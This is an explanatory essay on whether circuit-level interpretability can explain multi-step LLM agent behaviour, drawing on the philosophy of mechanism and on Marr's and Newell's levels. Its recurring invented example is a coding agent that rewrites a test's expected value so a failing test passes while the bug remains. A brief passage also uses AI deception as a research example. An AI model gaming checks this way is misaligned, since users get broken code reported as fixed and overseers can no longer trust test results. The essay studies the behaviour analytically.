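# Levels of explanation for AI agents: are circuits enough to explain a whole episode of behaviour?

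## What is to be explained when a language model acts over many steps

A large language model is a neural network that has learned to continue text. An AI agent uses such a model to run commands, open web pages or edit files, and then chooses its next step based on the results. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a network's behaviour by the computations inside it, and most of its successes so far concern a single output from a fixed input. To explain an agent's behaviour over a whole episode, we could explain each step by the computations active at that step and then join the steps. We may also need concepts such as goals, strategies and attractors, which those computations carry out but which a diagram of them would not label.

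### Inside a forward pass

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A forward pass is one run of the network from its input to a probability distribution over the next token. The software picks a token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so a reply of twenty tokens takes twenty forward passes.

Nearly all current models are transformers, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe their inner bookkeeping as a running sum. For each token position the network keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer adds to it:

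r_ℓ = r_(ℓ−1) + (output of the attention heads in layer ℓ) + (output of the MLP in layer ℓ)

Attention heads move information from one token position to another, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at each position separately. The intermediate numbers the network computes, including those in the residual stream, are called its activations. Because the layers add their outputs together, researchers can break the sum down into what each component contributed.

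A single number in this list seldom means anything on its own, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or patterns in the activations that stand for a concept a person can name, such as Texas or the sound at the end of a line of verse. Barez and colleagues also require that turning a feature up or down change the behaviour that goes with the concept. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The model completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". When the researchers suppressed its Texas features and switched on California features instead, it answered "Sacramento".

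A circuit is a set of connected components or features that carries out an identifiable computation within a forward pass. The standard example is induction, in which a model continues a repeated pattern, such as predicting C after the tokens A B C A B. One attention head records at each position which token came just before it. A later head can then locate the token that followed the earlier B, which is C, and raise its probability. Circuits in large models are messier than this, and Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in behaviour.

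### Patching activations and tracing features

Activation patching is an experiment on two runs of the same network. Suppose a model completes a sentence about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris" and the same sentence about the Colosseum with "Rome". The experimenter records the activations of some set of components S during the Colosseum run, writes them into the Eiffel Tower run, and lets the rest of the computation proceed. If the answer moves towards "Rome", the components in S carry information about which building the sentence is about. In symbols, for an input x, a network f and a score M (here the model's preference for "Paris" over "Rome"), the effect of S is

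s_S(x) = M(f(x)) − M(f(x) with S replaced)

The method depends on closely matched runs. For example, if two sentences differ only in one name, any change in the answer must come from that name.

An attribution graph starts from one output and works backwards. Lindsey and colleagues first trained a replacement model, in which 30 million features that are easier to read stand in for the MLPs of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The graph's nodes are the features active on a given prompt, and its edges give the direct effect of one feature on another. This effect is the source feature's activation multiplied by how well its output, after passing through the residual stream and attention heads, matches what the target feature responds to. Extra nodes hold the error wherever the replacement model differs from the original. The method takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why the heads attended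 where they did. Since the graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about the original until someone tests it by intervening on the original.

Attribution graphs can show that a model represents possible rhymes before it writes a line of verse. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break, before the second line had begun. Features for the sound of "it" helped activate features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit", and the "rabbit" features then promoted the word itself at the end of the line. The researchers had first supposed that the model, which writes one token at a time, would look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

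The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, and the model wrote towards "habit" instead, changing the words before the rhyme to fit. Steering at other tokens did not have this effect. In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected features for "rabbit" or "green" and had the model rewrite the line. It ended on the injected word in 70 per cent of cases.

Here, "the model planned the rhyme" means that features active at one place, before the line is written, shape that line, and that changing them changes the line predictably. It is unclear how common this is. Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in about half of the poems they examined, and they cannot tell whether the model improvised the others or the replacement model missed the features. Their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published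 are the successes.

The plan also covers only one line of verse, and the model wrote every word of that line. According to Barez and colleagues, most methods for finding circuits identify the computation behind one specific token, and behaviour spread over many tokens remains hard to isolate and summarise. With an agent, part of what the model reads next also comes from outside the model.

### The agent loop

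In engineering terms, an agent is a language model plus a harness. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses "harness" for the ordinary program code around the model. This code assembles the model's input, processes its answers, calls the tools and repeats this cycle without a person in between. The context at step t, written h_t, is all the text the model has before it: the instructions, its own earlier outputs and the results that came back.

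- The model produces an action a_t, which is a draw from its policy: a_t ∼ π(· | h_t). A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.
- The environment carries out the action and returns an observation o_(t+1).
- The harness adds both to the context: h_(t+1) = (h_t, a_t, o_(t+1)).

This notation simplifies the one in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026), which also includes the state of the environment and a function that maps that state and the agent's action to the next state. The model receives the observation but never the whole state. The trajectory is the full sequence h_1, a_1, o_2, h_2, a_2 and so on, to the end of the episode. Its probability is a product of policy terms and environment terms.

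Usually the network's weights do not change during an episode, and the model has no memory apart from its context. Steps 1 to 13 can therefore affect the model's choice at step 14 only through the context at that step, h_14. A step also involves many forward passes. One edit to a file may run to hundreds of tokens, each with its own forward pass and, in principle, its own attribution graph.

Aghzal and colleagues identify two assumptions behind the usual search for circuits that are harder to meet when a model acts in a loop. Localizability is the assumption that a small set of components and token positions within a single step accounts for the behaviour. Stationarity is the assumption that the researcher has a fixed baseline to patch from. An agent's context grows with every action, and the environment changes too, so no two steps form a matched pair as the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum sentences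 do. Aghzal and colleagues tried circuit methods on a web-browsing agent and recovered only part of the mechanism.

### A coding agent edits the test

In an invented example, a user tells a coding agent to fix a bug so that a failing test passes. The test runs the program and compares the result with an expected value. For thirteen steps the agent reads files, tries different changes to the program and reruns the test, which keeps failing. At step 14 it opens the test file and changes the expected value to whatever the faulty program returns, so the test passes even though the bug is still there.

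Here are four explanations, each in a sentence.

- Circuit: at the token where the model named the file to edit, features for the failing test and the mismatched value, carried forward by certain attention heads, raised the probability of the test file's name above that of the program file.
- Algorithm: the agent runs a search in which it tries the most promising edit that might turn "fail" into "pass", crosses it off if it does not work, and moves on to the next, and by step 14 the next one was the test.
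- Goal: the agent was after a passing test, a correct program was only one way to get it, and editing the test was another.
- Attractor: once a context has filled up with failed repairs, episodes that began quite differently tend to end in a changed test, and seldom turn back.

All four could be true of the same episode. They describe it at different levels of detail, and they would lead an engineer to look for a fix in different places.

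### Three questions about one episode

"Why did the agent edit the test?" can mean at least three things, and much disagreement about explaining agents comes from running them together.

One question is why the agent took a particular action at a particular step. Here the context h_14 is fixed, and the task is to explain why the model edited the test instead of changing the program a fourteenth time. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, phrase the question as "why this action now", relative to the alternatives available in the agent's current state. It applies to good actions as well as bad ones. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) addresses it whether or not the run contains an error, and its method narrows the answer down to particular sentences in the record of the run.

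It can also mean, "Why did the episode go this way?" Then h_14 needs explaining too, since the agent's own actions helped to produce the failed repairs in it. Suppose that the agent misread the cause of the bug at step 3, and that steps 4 to 13 were competent repairs to the wrong function. Even a thorough study of step 14 would examine only the point where the trouble surfaced, 11 steps after the misreading. *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, a position paper by Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, makes the general point that after a wrong decision an agent may execute any number of steps properly before the bad outcome appears, so methods that start from the outcome risk analysing the wrong point.

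The question can also be why a behaviour recurs. For example, an engineer might look through a thousand runs and find a changed test in sixty of them. The engineer then needs to explain why this happens as often as it does across different bugs and code, when no two of the sixty contexts match word for word.

A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog proposes a standard that helps to distinguish these: a good explanation of a behaviour should help one predict what the model will do on related but different inputs. For step 14, that might mean predicting the action if the last error message had been missing from the context. For the episode, it would mean predicting what would follow if the diagnosis at step 3 were correct. An explanation of the sixty runs should give some idea of how the count changes when the instructions forbid edits to test files. An explanation that supports one of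 these predictions may not support the others.

### The chaining view and the higher-level view

The chaining view holds that explaining each step by its circuits, and joining the steps, explains the trajectory. Every token of every action comes from a forward pass, a computation that researchers can in principle inspect. Earlier steps affect later ones only through the context, which the harness records. The environment has a mechanism too; for example, the test failed because the program returned one number and the test file contained another. On this view, these explanations together leave no gap between the user's request and the changed test. Saying that the agent "wanted a passing test" gives a long series of events a short name, which is useful in conversation but doesn't identify a further cause. A defender of this view can grant that today's tools fall well short of such an account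 and still see the problem as a lack of tools rather than a flaw in the idea. Barez and colleagues, discussing mechanistic analysis in general, call its present limits "open challenges but not fundamental barriers".

On the higher-level view, some facts about trajectories can be explained only by constructs such as goals, policies or attractors, which circuits implement. Its supporters can accept that circuits produce every token, because their argument is about what would have happened in other cases. Had the error message at step 13 been worded differently, other features would have been active at step 14, but the agent might still have edited the test. A model with different circuits might have edited it too. If the outcome stays the same while the circuits vary, a list of the circuits that were active in one episode includes much that made no difference, and it may leave out what the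 cases have in common. On this view, "the agent was trying to make the test pass" describes that common factor, and it can be tested like any other causal claim.

Published work on agents contains positions close to this one. Chaduvula and colleagues hold that the unit of explanation has shifted from the single prediction to the trajectory, and they note that circuit research still focuses on a single inference step. In a position paper, Aghzal and colleagues separate surface-level failures, such as a missing bracket in a command, from trajectory-level failures, in which each output may be coherent but the agent decided to do the wrong thing. They add that the same computation inside the model can lead to different outcomes when the environment differs, as when a website changes its content between two visits. But they conclude that mechanistic methods must be extended to planning and to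 the way trajectories form, and someone on the chaining side could accept most of that.

The two views largely agree about a single step but differ over how to explain the whole episode and its recurrence. If a researcher had a complete and correct circuit explanation for every token of the coding agent's fourteen steps, along with a log of everything the environment returned, then on the chaining view the researcher would know why the agent edited the test. On the higher-level view, the researcher would know how the edit happened at step 14, but might still not know whether the agent would have made it at step 15 or step 20 if something had prevented it at step 14.

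## Mechanistic explanation and levels of parts and wholes

Both views treat circuits as mechanisms, but they differ on what else an explanation of an agent needs. Philosophers of science have a detailed account of mechanisms, developed mostly with biology in mind. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one.

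### Parts and what they do

Entities are the parts of a mechanism, and activities are what those parts do. For example, when one nerve cell signals to another, it releases molecules that drift across a gap and bind to receptors on the second cell, which changes that cell's voltage. The molecules and receptors are entities, and drifting and binding are activities. Organisation matters too, since the cells must lie close together and the activities must happen in the right order and at the right rate. If we draw a mechanism as A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity, and the explanation is incomplete if nobody can say what that activity is.

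The induction circuit fits this definition. Its entities include two attention heads and the residual stream that carries information between them. Its activities are recording and searching: the first head records earlier tokens, and the second searches that record. The first head has to be in an earlier layer so that the record is available to the second. The starting condition is the text A B C A B, and the finishing condition is a high probability for C as the next token.

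Machamer and colleagues confined their claims to molecular biology and neurobiology, and left open whether the analysis extends to "cognitive or social mechanisms". Other philosophers have since applied it to artificial neural networks. In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza counts neurons, layers and circuits as entities, and operations such as activation as activities.

### Levels within one mechanism

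For mechanists, a thing is at a lower level than some behaviour if it is a working part of the mechanism that produces that behaviour. For example, the opening of a sodium channel is part of how a nerve cell's voltage changes, and that change is part of how the cell signals to its neighbour, which gives three levels. This usage is narrower than the common one, in which "higher level" can mean larger, more abstract or belonging to a different science, as when people place psychology above chemistry.

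Size alone does not determine a thing's level. A web server that an agent queries is far bigger than an attention head, but it is at neither a higher nor a lower level, because neither is part of the other. Not every physical part of a thing belongs to the mechanism for a given behaviour, either. For example, the roundworm *C. elegans* backs away when touched on the head, and only some of its cells contribute to that response. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, call the relation between a contributing part and the mechanism "constitutive relevance". They add that a mechanism is always the mechanism of something the worm does, not of the worm itself. Likewise, to ask for a coding agent's mechanism, we have to specify a behaviour, such as repairing a bug.

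### Testing whether something is a working part

Carl Craver proposed a test for constitutive relevance, called mutual manipulability, in his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*. Suppose a system S does something, ψ, and a candidate part X does something, φ. X's doing φ is constitutively relevant to S's doing ψ if three conditions hold:

1. X is part of S.
2. Some change to φ changes ψ. If an experimenter sets φ to a value φ₁, then ψ takes a value f(φ₁) that depends on it.
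3. Some change to ψ changes φ. If an experimenter sets ψ to ψ₁, then φ takes a value g(ψ₁).

Meeting all three conditions is enough to show that a part is relevant, but Craver did not claim that every relevant part must meet them. To show that a part is irrelevant, an experimenter has to find that changing the part does not affect the behaviour of the whole, and that changing the behaviour of the whole does not affect the part. If only one of these changes has an effect, the test is inconclusive.

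An experimenter can remove a touch-sensitive neuron from the worm and see whether the worm still backs away when touched, or stimulate the neuron and see whether the worm backs away without being touched. Both experiments change the part and observe the whole. To test the third condition, the experimenter taps the worm's head and records whether the neuron fires.

The same experiments work on the second head in the induction circuit. A researcher can set the head's output to zero while the model processes A B C A B, and check whether the probability of C falls. The researcher can also copy in the head's activations from a matched run in which D followed B, and check whether the model gives D a higher probability than C. For the third condition, the researcher records whether the head behaves differently on texts that repeat and texts that don't. Activation patching covers only the changes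 from part to whole, so meeting Craver's test also requires these recordings.

In the coding agent, the candidate part might be the test runner, the program that runs the test and prints the result. Here ψ is the agent's whole effort from the failing test to its final edit. If the harness replaces the runner's output with a false "passed" at step 5, the agent will probably stop early. If a new episode starts with a failing test, the agent will call the runner repeatedly. The runner therefore counts as a working part of the agent's bug-fixing. Suppose the harness also writes a developer log that the model never reads. The log grows as the agent works, but editing it changes nothing the agent does, so it meets the third condition but not the second.

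### Can one intervene on a whole?

Craver took his idea of an intervention from the philosopher James Woodward, who holds that X is causally relevant to Y if one can change Y by intervening on X. The intervention must affect Y only through X. If it also affects Y in some other way, the experimenter cannot tell whether the change in X caused the change in Y.

Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, argue that the third condition cannot meet this requirement. A mechanism's behaviour just is its parts acting together, so nobody can change the behaviour without changing at least one part. For example, an experimenter cannot alter how the coding agent makes its repair while leaving every forward pass and tool call as it was. Baumgartner and Gebharter conclude that, under Woodward's theory, Craver's test implies either that nothing is ever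 constitutively relevant to anything or that constitution is a kind of causation. Mechanists can accept neither, because they hold that some parts are constitutively relevant and that parts do not cause the wholes they belong to. As the philosopher David Lewis pointed out, speaking a whole sentence does not cause one to speak its first half.

Craver and colleagues reply that the experiments never intervene on the whole. The experimenter taps the worm's head, which is the starting condition, ψ_in, and watches for the backward movement, which is the finishing condition, ψ_out. On this reading there are three causal tests:

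- Bring about ψ_in while blocking φ, and see whether ψ_out fails or changes.
- Produce φ directly, and see whether ψ_out follows.
- Bring about ψ_in, and see whether φ occurs on the way to ψ_out.

If all three experiments succeed, the part lies on a causal path, ψ_in → … → φ → … → ψ_out. Harinen (2014), in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness*, had already proposed a similar account. Craver and colleagues also require the activity to be of the same kind and in an overlapping range across the experiments. Their example is a neuron that fires faster when a hair brushes the worm's head. Extreme stimulation can kill this neuron, but no amount of brushing will, so the two results do not belong to one causal path from the touch to the neuron's death.

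The matching requirement is useful when steering a language model by turning features up or down. Pushing a feature far beyond any value it reaches on ordinary text may change the output, but that does not show that the feature has the same effect in an ordinary run. The requirement also applies to a forged test report, which has to look like something the test runner could have printed.

This reply has not ended the dispute. In *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, Baumgartner and Casini deny that the revised test keeps the spirit of the original without its confusion. They note that Craver's theory was meant both to treat constitution as a non-causal explanatory relation and to separate the working parts from the rest. The first aim does look hard to keep if being a working part just means lying on a causal path. The experiments on the attention head are sound either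 way, since each is an ordinary causal test. But the steps of an agent's episode also lie on a causal path, so the question of what makes something a part rather than a cause arises there too.

### Steps as causes and steps as parts

Wesley Salmon, in a 1984 book on scientific explanation, distinguished two ways of explaining an event. An etiological explanation, also called a causal-sequence explanation, describes the earlier events that led to it, and a constitutive explanation describes its parts and their organisation. To explain why worms back away from a touch, one could trace how the behaviour evolved or show how the neurons and muscles carry it out.

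A circuit explains a step constitutively. When the coding agent names the test file at step 14, the combined activity of the attention heads and MLPs is the forward pass that produces the name. The misreading of the bug at step 3 was an earlier event, not a part of step 14, and it affected that step by leaving text in the context. An explanation of the edit that links step 3 to step 14 is therefore a causal-sequence explanation, however well a researcher understands the circuits at both steps.

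The chaining view thus combines explanations of how an action was carried out with explanations of what caused it, and its critics can say that the second kind never turns into the first. With a better account of the circuits at step 3, we learn more about an earlier cause of the edit, but not how the edit was carried out.

Defenders of chaining have a good answer to this, which is to treat the whole episode, from the user's request to the changed test, as the phenomenon to be explained. Step 3 then lies between the episode's start and finish, so by Craver and colleagues' own standard it is a candidate for being a working part of the episode. Step 3 can be both a cause of step 14 and a part of the episode, just as the first note of a tune comes before the second and belongs to the tune. The joined steps would then explain the episode constitutively.

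However, Machamer and colleagues also require mechanisms to be regular, meaning that they work the same way under the same conditions, always or for the most part. A researcher cannot establish this from the record of one run. The agent may have reached the test file at step 14 only because the software happened to pick an unlikely token at step 9, and on another run it might have found the bug. To describe a mechanism, a researcher has to say which parts of the sequence would recur.

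Machamer and colleagues call an abstract description of a type of mechanism a schema. Biologists form one by removing detail from particular cases, such as by replacing a particular DNA sequence with "any DNA sequence". One possible schema for the changed-test episodes is that a test fails, the agent attempts a repair, a report of failure enters the context, this repeats several times, and the agent edits the test. Such a schema could be false. It might fit all sixty runs that ended in a changed test, or only the twenty in which the agent had misread the bug. Removing detail does not by itself make a schema apply to more cases. In some RNA viruses, for example, the schema for making protein is "RNA → protein", which is very abstract but holds for few organisms.

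### The loop as a mechanism

The mechanism behind an episode of behaviour includes the harness, the context, the tools and the environment as well as the model. Some agents also keep notes in files, and these notes count as parts of the mechanism if the agent reads them back and acts on them.

The mechanist account does not require these parts to sit inside one object. Craver and colleagues note that a mechanism's boundaries often differ from those of bodies and cells. Signalling between nerve cells involves two cells and the gap between them, and the mechanism by which a river erodes its bank does not belong to any single object. They also allow for feedback and for one part to act again at later stages, as the lungs do in breathing. Research on a mechanism often involves its surroundings too. Zednik, in *Mechanisms in Cognitive Science*, describes William Bechtel's advice to "look up" at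 the environment, because it may contain regularities that the mechanism relies on. A coding agent's repairs, for example, may depend on error messages that usually name the faulty line.

An account of an agent can therefore be mechanistic without mentioning a circuit. Suppose an engineer asks why the agent made thirteen attempts before it touched the test file. Perhaps the harness returned only "failed" each time, without the value the program had produced, so the agent learned little from each attempt about what to try next. Each part in this explanation does something identifiable, and the engineer can test the explanation by having the harness return the value.

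This explanation assumes that the model will respond to "failed" with another attempt. Machamer and colleagues accept such stopping points. They observe that explanations "bottom out" in parts that researchers in a field treat as unproblematic, and that molecular biologists rarely go down to the quantum level to explain a chemical bond. But the stopping point has to suit the question. If the engineer wants to know why the model chose the test file over the program, the explanation can't assume that choice. It has to describe what happens inside the network or account for the choice in some other way.

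A description above the circuits can also be mechanistic, so the idea of mechanism supports the chaining view less than the word might suggest. It also supports the higher-level view less than that view's supporters want. The test runner and the context are identifiable parts, but a goal or an attractor is not another such part. If a goal explains the episode, it has to do so as a feature of how the parts are organised or of what the whole does.

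### Taking a system apart

William Bechtel and Robert Richardson's book on scientific discovery, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* treats as a starting point for current work on mechanisms, describes two strategies for finding them. Decomposition divides a system into parts, or its behaviour into simpler operations. Localisation then matches the operations to the parts. Rabiza's example of these strategies succeeding is a 2021 study in which Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI examined an image-recognition network. They sorted the neurons of the first five convolutional layers into families and traced how simple edge filters feed into line detectors, which feed into curve detectors. They then set out to build the algorithm they had inferred into a new network from scratch, a demanding test of whether they had found the right parts.

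Both strategies work best on systems that Herbert Simon, in his 1962 essay *The Architecture of Complexity*, called nearly decomposable. The parts of such a system interact much more strongly within each subsystem than across subsystems. In the short run, each subsystem behaves almost independently, and in the long run it depends on the others only through their aggregate behaviour. Simon's example is a building with well-insulated rooms. The air in each room quickly settles to one temperature, while the differences between rooms fade slowly. Predicting this slow change requires only the average temperature of each room.

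An agent meets the short-run half of Simon's condition very well, but not the long-run half. Once the context is fixed, a forward pass runs to its end without any contact with the test runner. A researcher can therefore take h_14 from the record, give it to the model alone and study that step, which is why circuit methods can be applied to agents at all. Over a whole episode, though, the agent's steps can depend heavily on exactly what the runner sends back between them. The runner sends back very little text, but a single word, "passed" instead of "failed", can end the episode, and no average of the runner's outputs could replace that word.

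Localisation can fail even when decomposition succeeds. Suppose we want to find where the agent keeps track of the repairs it has already tried. The record is text in the context, but it affects the next action only because attention heads read it. Looking for a single component that holds this memory would therefore miss either the text or the heads. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) raises a similar worry about systems whose thinking extends into their surroundings, where a feature inside the model may only point to a process spread across the rest of the system.

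### Are functional explanations only sketches?

One of the four explanations of the changed test was that the agent runs a search, trying the most promising edit, ruling it out if it fails and moving on to the next. This is a functional explanation, because it describes operations without specifying which parts perform them. Zednik reports a dispute in cognitive science over whether such explanations are adequate on their own.

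Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argue that functional analyses are mechanism sketches, which correctly describe some features of a mechanism and leave the rest to be filled in. David Kaplan and Craver propose that the variables in an explanatory model should correspond to parts, activities, properties or organisational features of the mechanism, and that the dependencies between the variables should correspond to causal relations between the parts.

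Daniel Weiskopf replies that a functional model can be a complete explanation without meeting this standard. He points to a 1992 model of how people recognise objects, in which some links carry signals at infinite speed, which no link in a brain could do. Weiskopf says these links are not clearly placeholders for something more realistic, because they help researchers understand what synchronised firing contributes on its own. Zednik thinks this confuses making something intelligible with explaining it. A model with impossible parts may reproduce broad trends in behaviour, but it will probably miss details such as reaction times, and he expects researchers to replace those parts as they demand more of the model.

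Describing the coding agent's behaviour as a search depends largely on the claim that when a repair fails, the agent "crosses it off". An engineer could test this by deleting one failed repair from the context and seeing whether the agent tries it again. If it does, the agent was relying on that record to avoid repeating the repair, and the engineer has filled in part of the sketch. If the agent often repeats failed repairs that are still recorded in the context, it isn't crossing them off, and "search" is at best an idealisation. Piccinini and Craver's standard seems better for an engineer, because someone who wants to change the behaviour needs to know which part to change. However, meeting their standard does not always require an explanation at the level of circuits, since the missing part may be a section of the context or a line in the harness.

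### How philosophers of interpretability define it

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability by four properties of the explanations it seeks. The explanations are *model-level*, concerning the neural network in isolation, and *ontic*, referring to things that really exist in the network rather than to convenient fictions. They are also *causal-mechanistic*, tracing a continuous chain from cause to effect, and *falsifiable*. The causal-mechanistic requirement excludes explanations by purpose, such as "the heart is there to pump blood", and would seem to exclude "the agent was trying to make the test pass" as well.

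A model-level explanation leaves out the agent's loop. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish a language model, which returns a probability distribution over the next token, from a language model system, which is any software that uses the model to produce something. A model plus a method for picking tokens is already a system, so a strictly model-level explanation doesn't cover even the choice of the agent's first token. They acknowledge this limit: "Though models may think, only systems behave". They count an explanation as faithful if the intermediate values it predicts match the model's activations at each layer, a criterion that can't be applied to a test runner because it has no such layers.

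They say it is feasible to imagine a causal-mechanistic approach to systems, call the field's focus on models "historically contingent", and suggest that a new field could study the rest. The boundary between models and systems describes what interpretability researchers have mostly studied, so it does not support the chaining view's claim that the circuits are enough.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, define mechanistic interpretability more loosely, as the search for the mechanisms by which a model works. They think this search should look "down, around and up", a phrase they take from Bechtel. They hold that no single level of description is uniquely mechanistic, and that lower-level mechanisms are no more real or important than higher-level ones. They also doubt that a network has one true decomposition. When researchers extract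 features from a model, the number they find depends on experimental choices. Williams and colleagues suggest that different decompositions may suit different purposes, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception, whereas many researchers treat the variation as a sign that they have yet to find the right set of features.

Their examples concern networks, and they do not discuss the agent loop. Their view can still cover it, since a mechanism made of a model, a harness and a test runner differs from a circuit only in its parts. Under Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, an account of all fourteen steps could be ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable and still not count as mechanistic interpretability, because it includes the test runner. The chaining view requires such an account to explain how one step's output became the next step's context.

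## Marr's three levels applied to an agent

A person can know every part of a machine and how the parts interact without knowing what problem the machine solves. The neuroscientist David Marr (1982) thought vision research had this gap. He argued that fully understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels, which he introduced using the example of a supermarket cash register.

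### The cash register

At the computational level, we ask what the device does and why. The cash register adds: it maps a pair of prices such as (3, 4) to a total, 7. To explain why it adds instead of multiplying, Marr lists what shoppers expect of a bill:

- Buying nothing costs nothing, and buying nothing along with something costs the same as buying the something: a + 0 = a.
- The order in which goods reach the cashier makes no difference: a + b = b + a.
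- Splitting the goods into piles and paying for each pile makes no difference: (a + b) + c = a + (b + c).
- Returning an item for a refund brings the cost back to zero: a + (−a) = 0.

Strictly, these rules don't define addition uniquely, although Marr says they do. A register that combined prices by the formula ∛(a³ + b³) would satisfy all four, and would charge about $1.26 for two one-dollar items. We need a further rule, such as that n one-cent items cost n cents, to leave addition as the only candidate. Marr's method still works with this correction, but the example shows that a list of requirements can seem complete and still allow an unwanted solution.

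At the algorithmic level, we ask how the device represents its inputs and outputs, and what procedure turns the inputs into the outputs. Cash registers usually represent prices in decimal digits, add the rightmost digits first and carry when a sum exceeds 9. The representation affects which facts are easy to read off. For example, powers of 10 are easy to recognise in decimal notation, and powers of 2 in binary.

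The implementational level describes what physically carries out the procedure. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the register's transistors. W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built a tic-tac-toe-playing machine out of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, using a standard algorithm that many people had programmed on ordinary computers.

The levels constrain one another only loosely, so a fact may need explaining at just one or two of them. The afterimage from staring at a light bulb comes mainly from the physical mechanisms of the eye. The Necker cube is a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations. A network of nerve cells with two stable states may be part of the explanation, but few people would accept an account that left out the fact that the flat drawing fits two solid shapes equally well. Marr thought the computational level mattered most. He wrote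 that studying perception only through neurons is like studying bird flight only through feathers, whose structure makes sense only to someone who knows some aerodynamics.

### Three kinds of question about one system

Marr's levels are easy to confuse with the mechanists' levels of parts and wholes. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, call them levels of analysis, not levels of organisation. A transistor is part of an adding circuit, which is part of a cash register, but an algorithm for addition is not part of the function it computes. We can ask all three of Marr's questions about the whole register or about the adding circuit alone.

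On their reading, a researcher has to look outside the device to answer the "why" part of the computational question. Their example is the neural integrator, a network in the brainstem that turns signals about the eye's velocity into signals about its position. It computes

position now = earlier position + ∫ velocity dt

and it does so because the eye's actual position depends on its actual velocity in the same way. If the cells multiplied or factorised their inputs instead, the eye would end up pointing in the wrong direction. This reason is a fact about eyes, so a recording of the cells alone would not contain it.

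Bechtel and Shagrir also defend the algorithmic level against the view that implementation details are enough. In many cells, two components each suppress the other's activity. Modelling shows that this arrangement can act as a switch, which needs a strong signal to turn on and stays on until the signal has fallen much lower. It works across a broad range of parameter values, whatever the components are made of. Without general principles like this one, a biologist would have to simulate every case separately. The example gives the higher-level view some support, because one pattern can explain systems with different parts, but it doesn't show that an agent's goal is such a pattern.

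### Newell's knowledge level

In 1981 Allen Newell, a pioneer of AI research, proposed a level of description closer to how people explain each other's behaviour. He started from the levels computer engineers already used, such as electrical circuits, logic and programs. Each has its own medium, components and laws of behaviour. At the program level, for example, the medium is symbols. Above programs Newell placed the knowledge level, where the medium is knowledge and the components are goals, actions and a body. Its law of behaviour is the principle of rationality, under which an agent selects an action if it knows that the action will lead to one of its goals.

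At this level, predicting an agent's behaviour requires knowing its goals, knowledge and abilities, but not how it stores or processes that knowledge. If we attribute to the coding agent the goal of making the test pass, and the knowledge that changing the expected value would achieve this, we can predict without examining the network that it will edit the test.

But the principle predicts the edit too early. If the agent knew at step 1 that the edit would work, then under the principle it had no reason to try thirteen repairs first. Newell expected such failures. He called the knowledge level an approximation, noted that errors at lower levels produce behaviour it cannot explain, and said that describing an intelligent system also requires the program level. The agent in his theory never forgets what it has learned, whereas a language model may fail to use a line that is still in its context.

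Newell regarded his levels as more than points of view, and he presented the knowledge level as a scientific hypothesis that could be "dead wrong". So we need evidence that a language model agent has the goals we attribute to it, beyond the convenience of describing it that way.

### Carrying the levels over to language models

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) starts at the computational level with the training objective, which for language models is mainly predicting the next token. It describes work by R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues, who predicted from this objective, without looking inside the network, that a model would do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where that should not matter. GPT-4, released in 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30, but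 only 17 per cent of the time when it was 29. It also decoded 51 per cent of messages in a simple cipher when the message was a likely sentence, but 13 per cent when it was an unlikely string of words. Newer models may not make these errors.

At the algorithmic level, Ku and colleagues recommend the methods of cognitive psychology, such as inferring a procedure from characteristic mistakes. For example, models that take images as input get worse at finding an object defined by a combination of features as the number of other objects grows. This pattern, which people also show, suggests that the models process many items at once and mix up their features. At the implementational level, they compare activation patching with optogenetics, a technique for controlling selected neurons with light.

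*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, by He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), uses deception as its example. A computational analysis would define what lying is for an AI system, what purpose a lie serves and what counts as success. An algorithmic analysis would describe how the model represents the truth and the intention to deceive, and how it combines them to produce an answer. An implementation analysis would identify the layers and attention heads involved. He and colleagues judge that most interpretability research concerns implementation, that some has begun to address algorithms, and that the computational level remains relatively underexplored.

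Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, add a level of primitives, the basic operations from which an algorithm is built. They work through the recall of facts:

- Computational problem: complete a triple such as (France, capital, —) with the right answer.
- Algorithm: raise the scores of words associated with France, raise the scores of words associated with capitals, combine the scores and pick the highest.
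- Primitive: a key-value memory, in which detecting a pattern (the key) releases stored information (the value).
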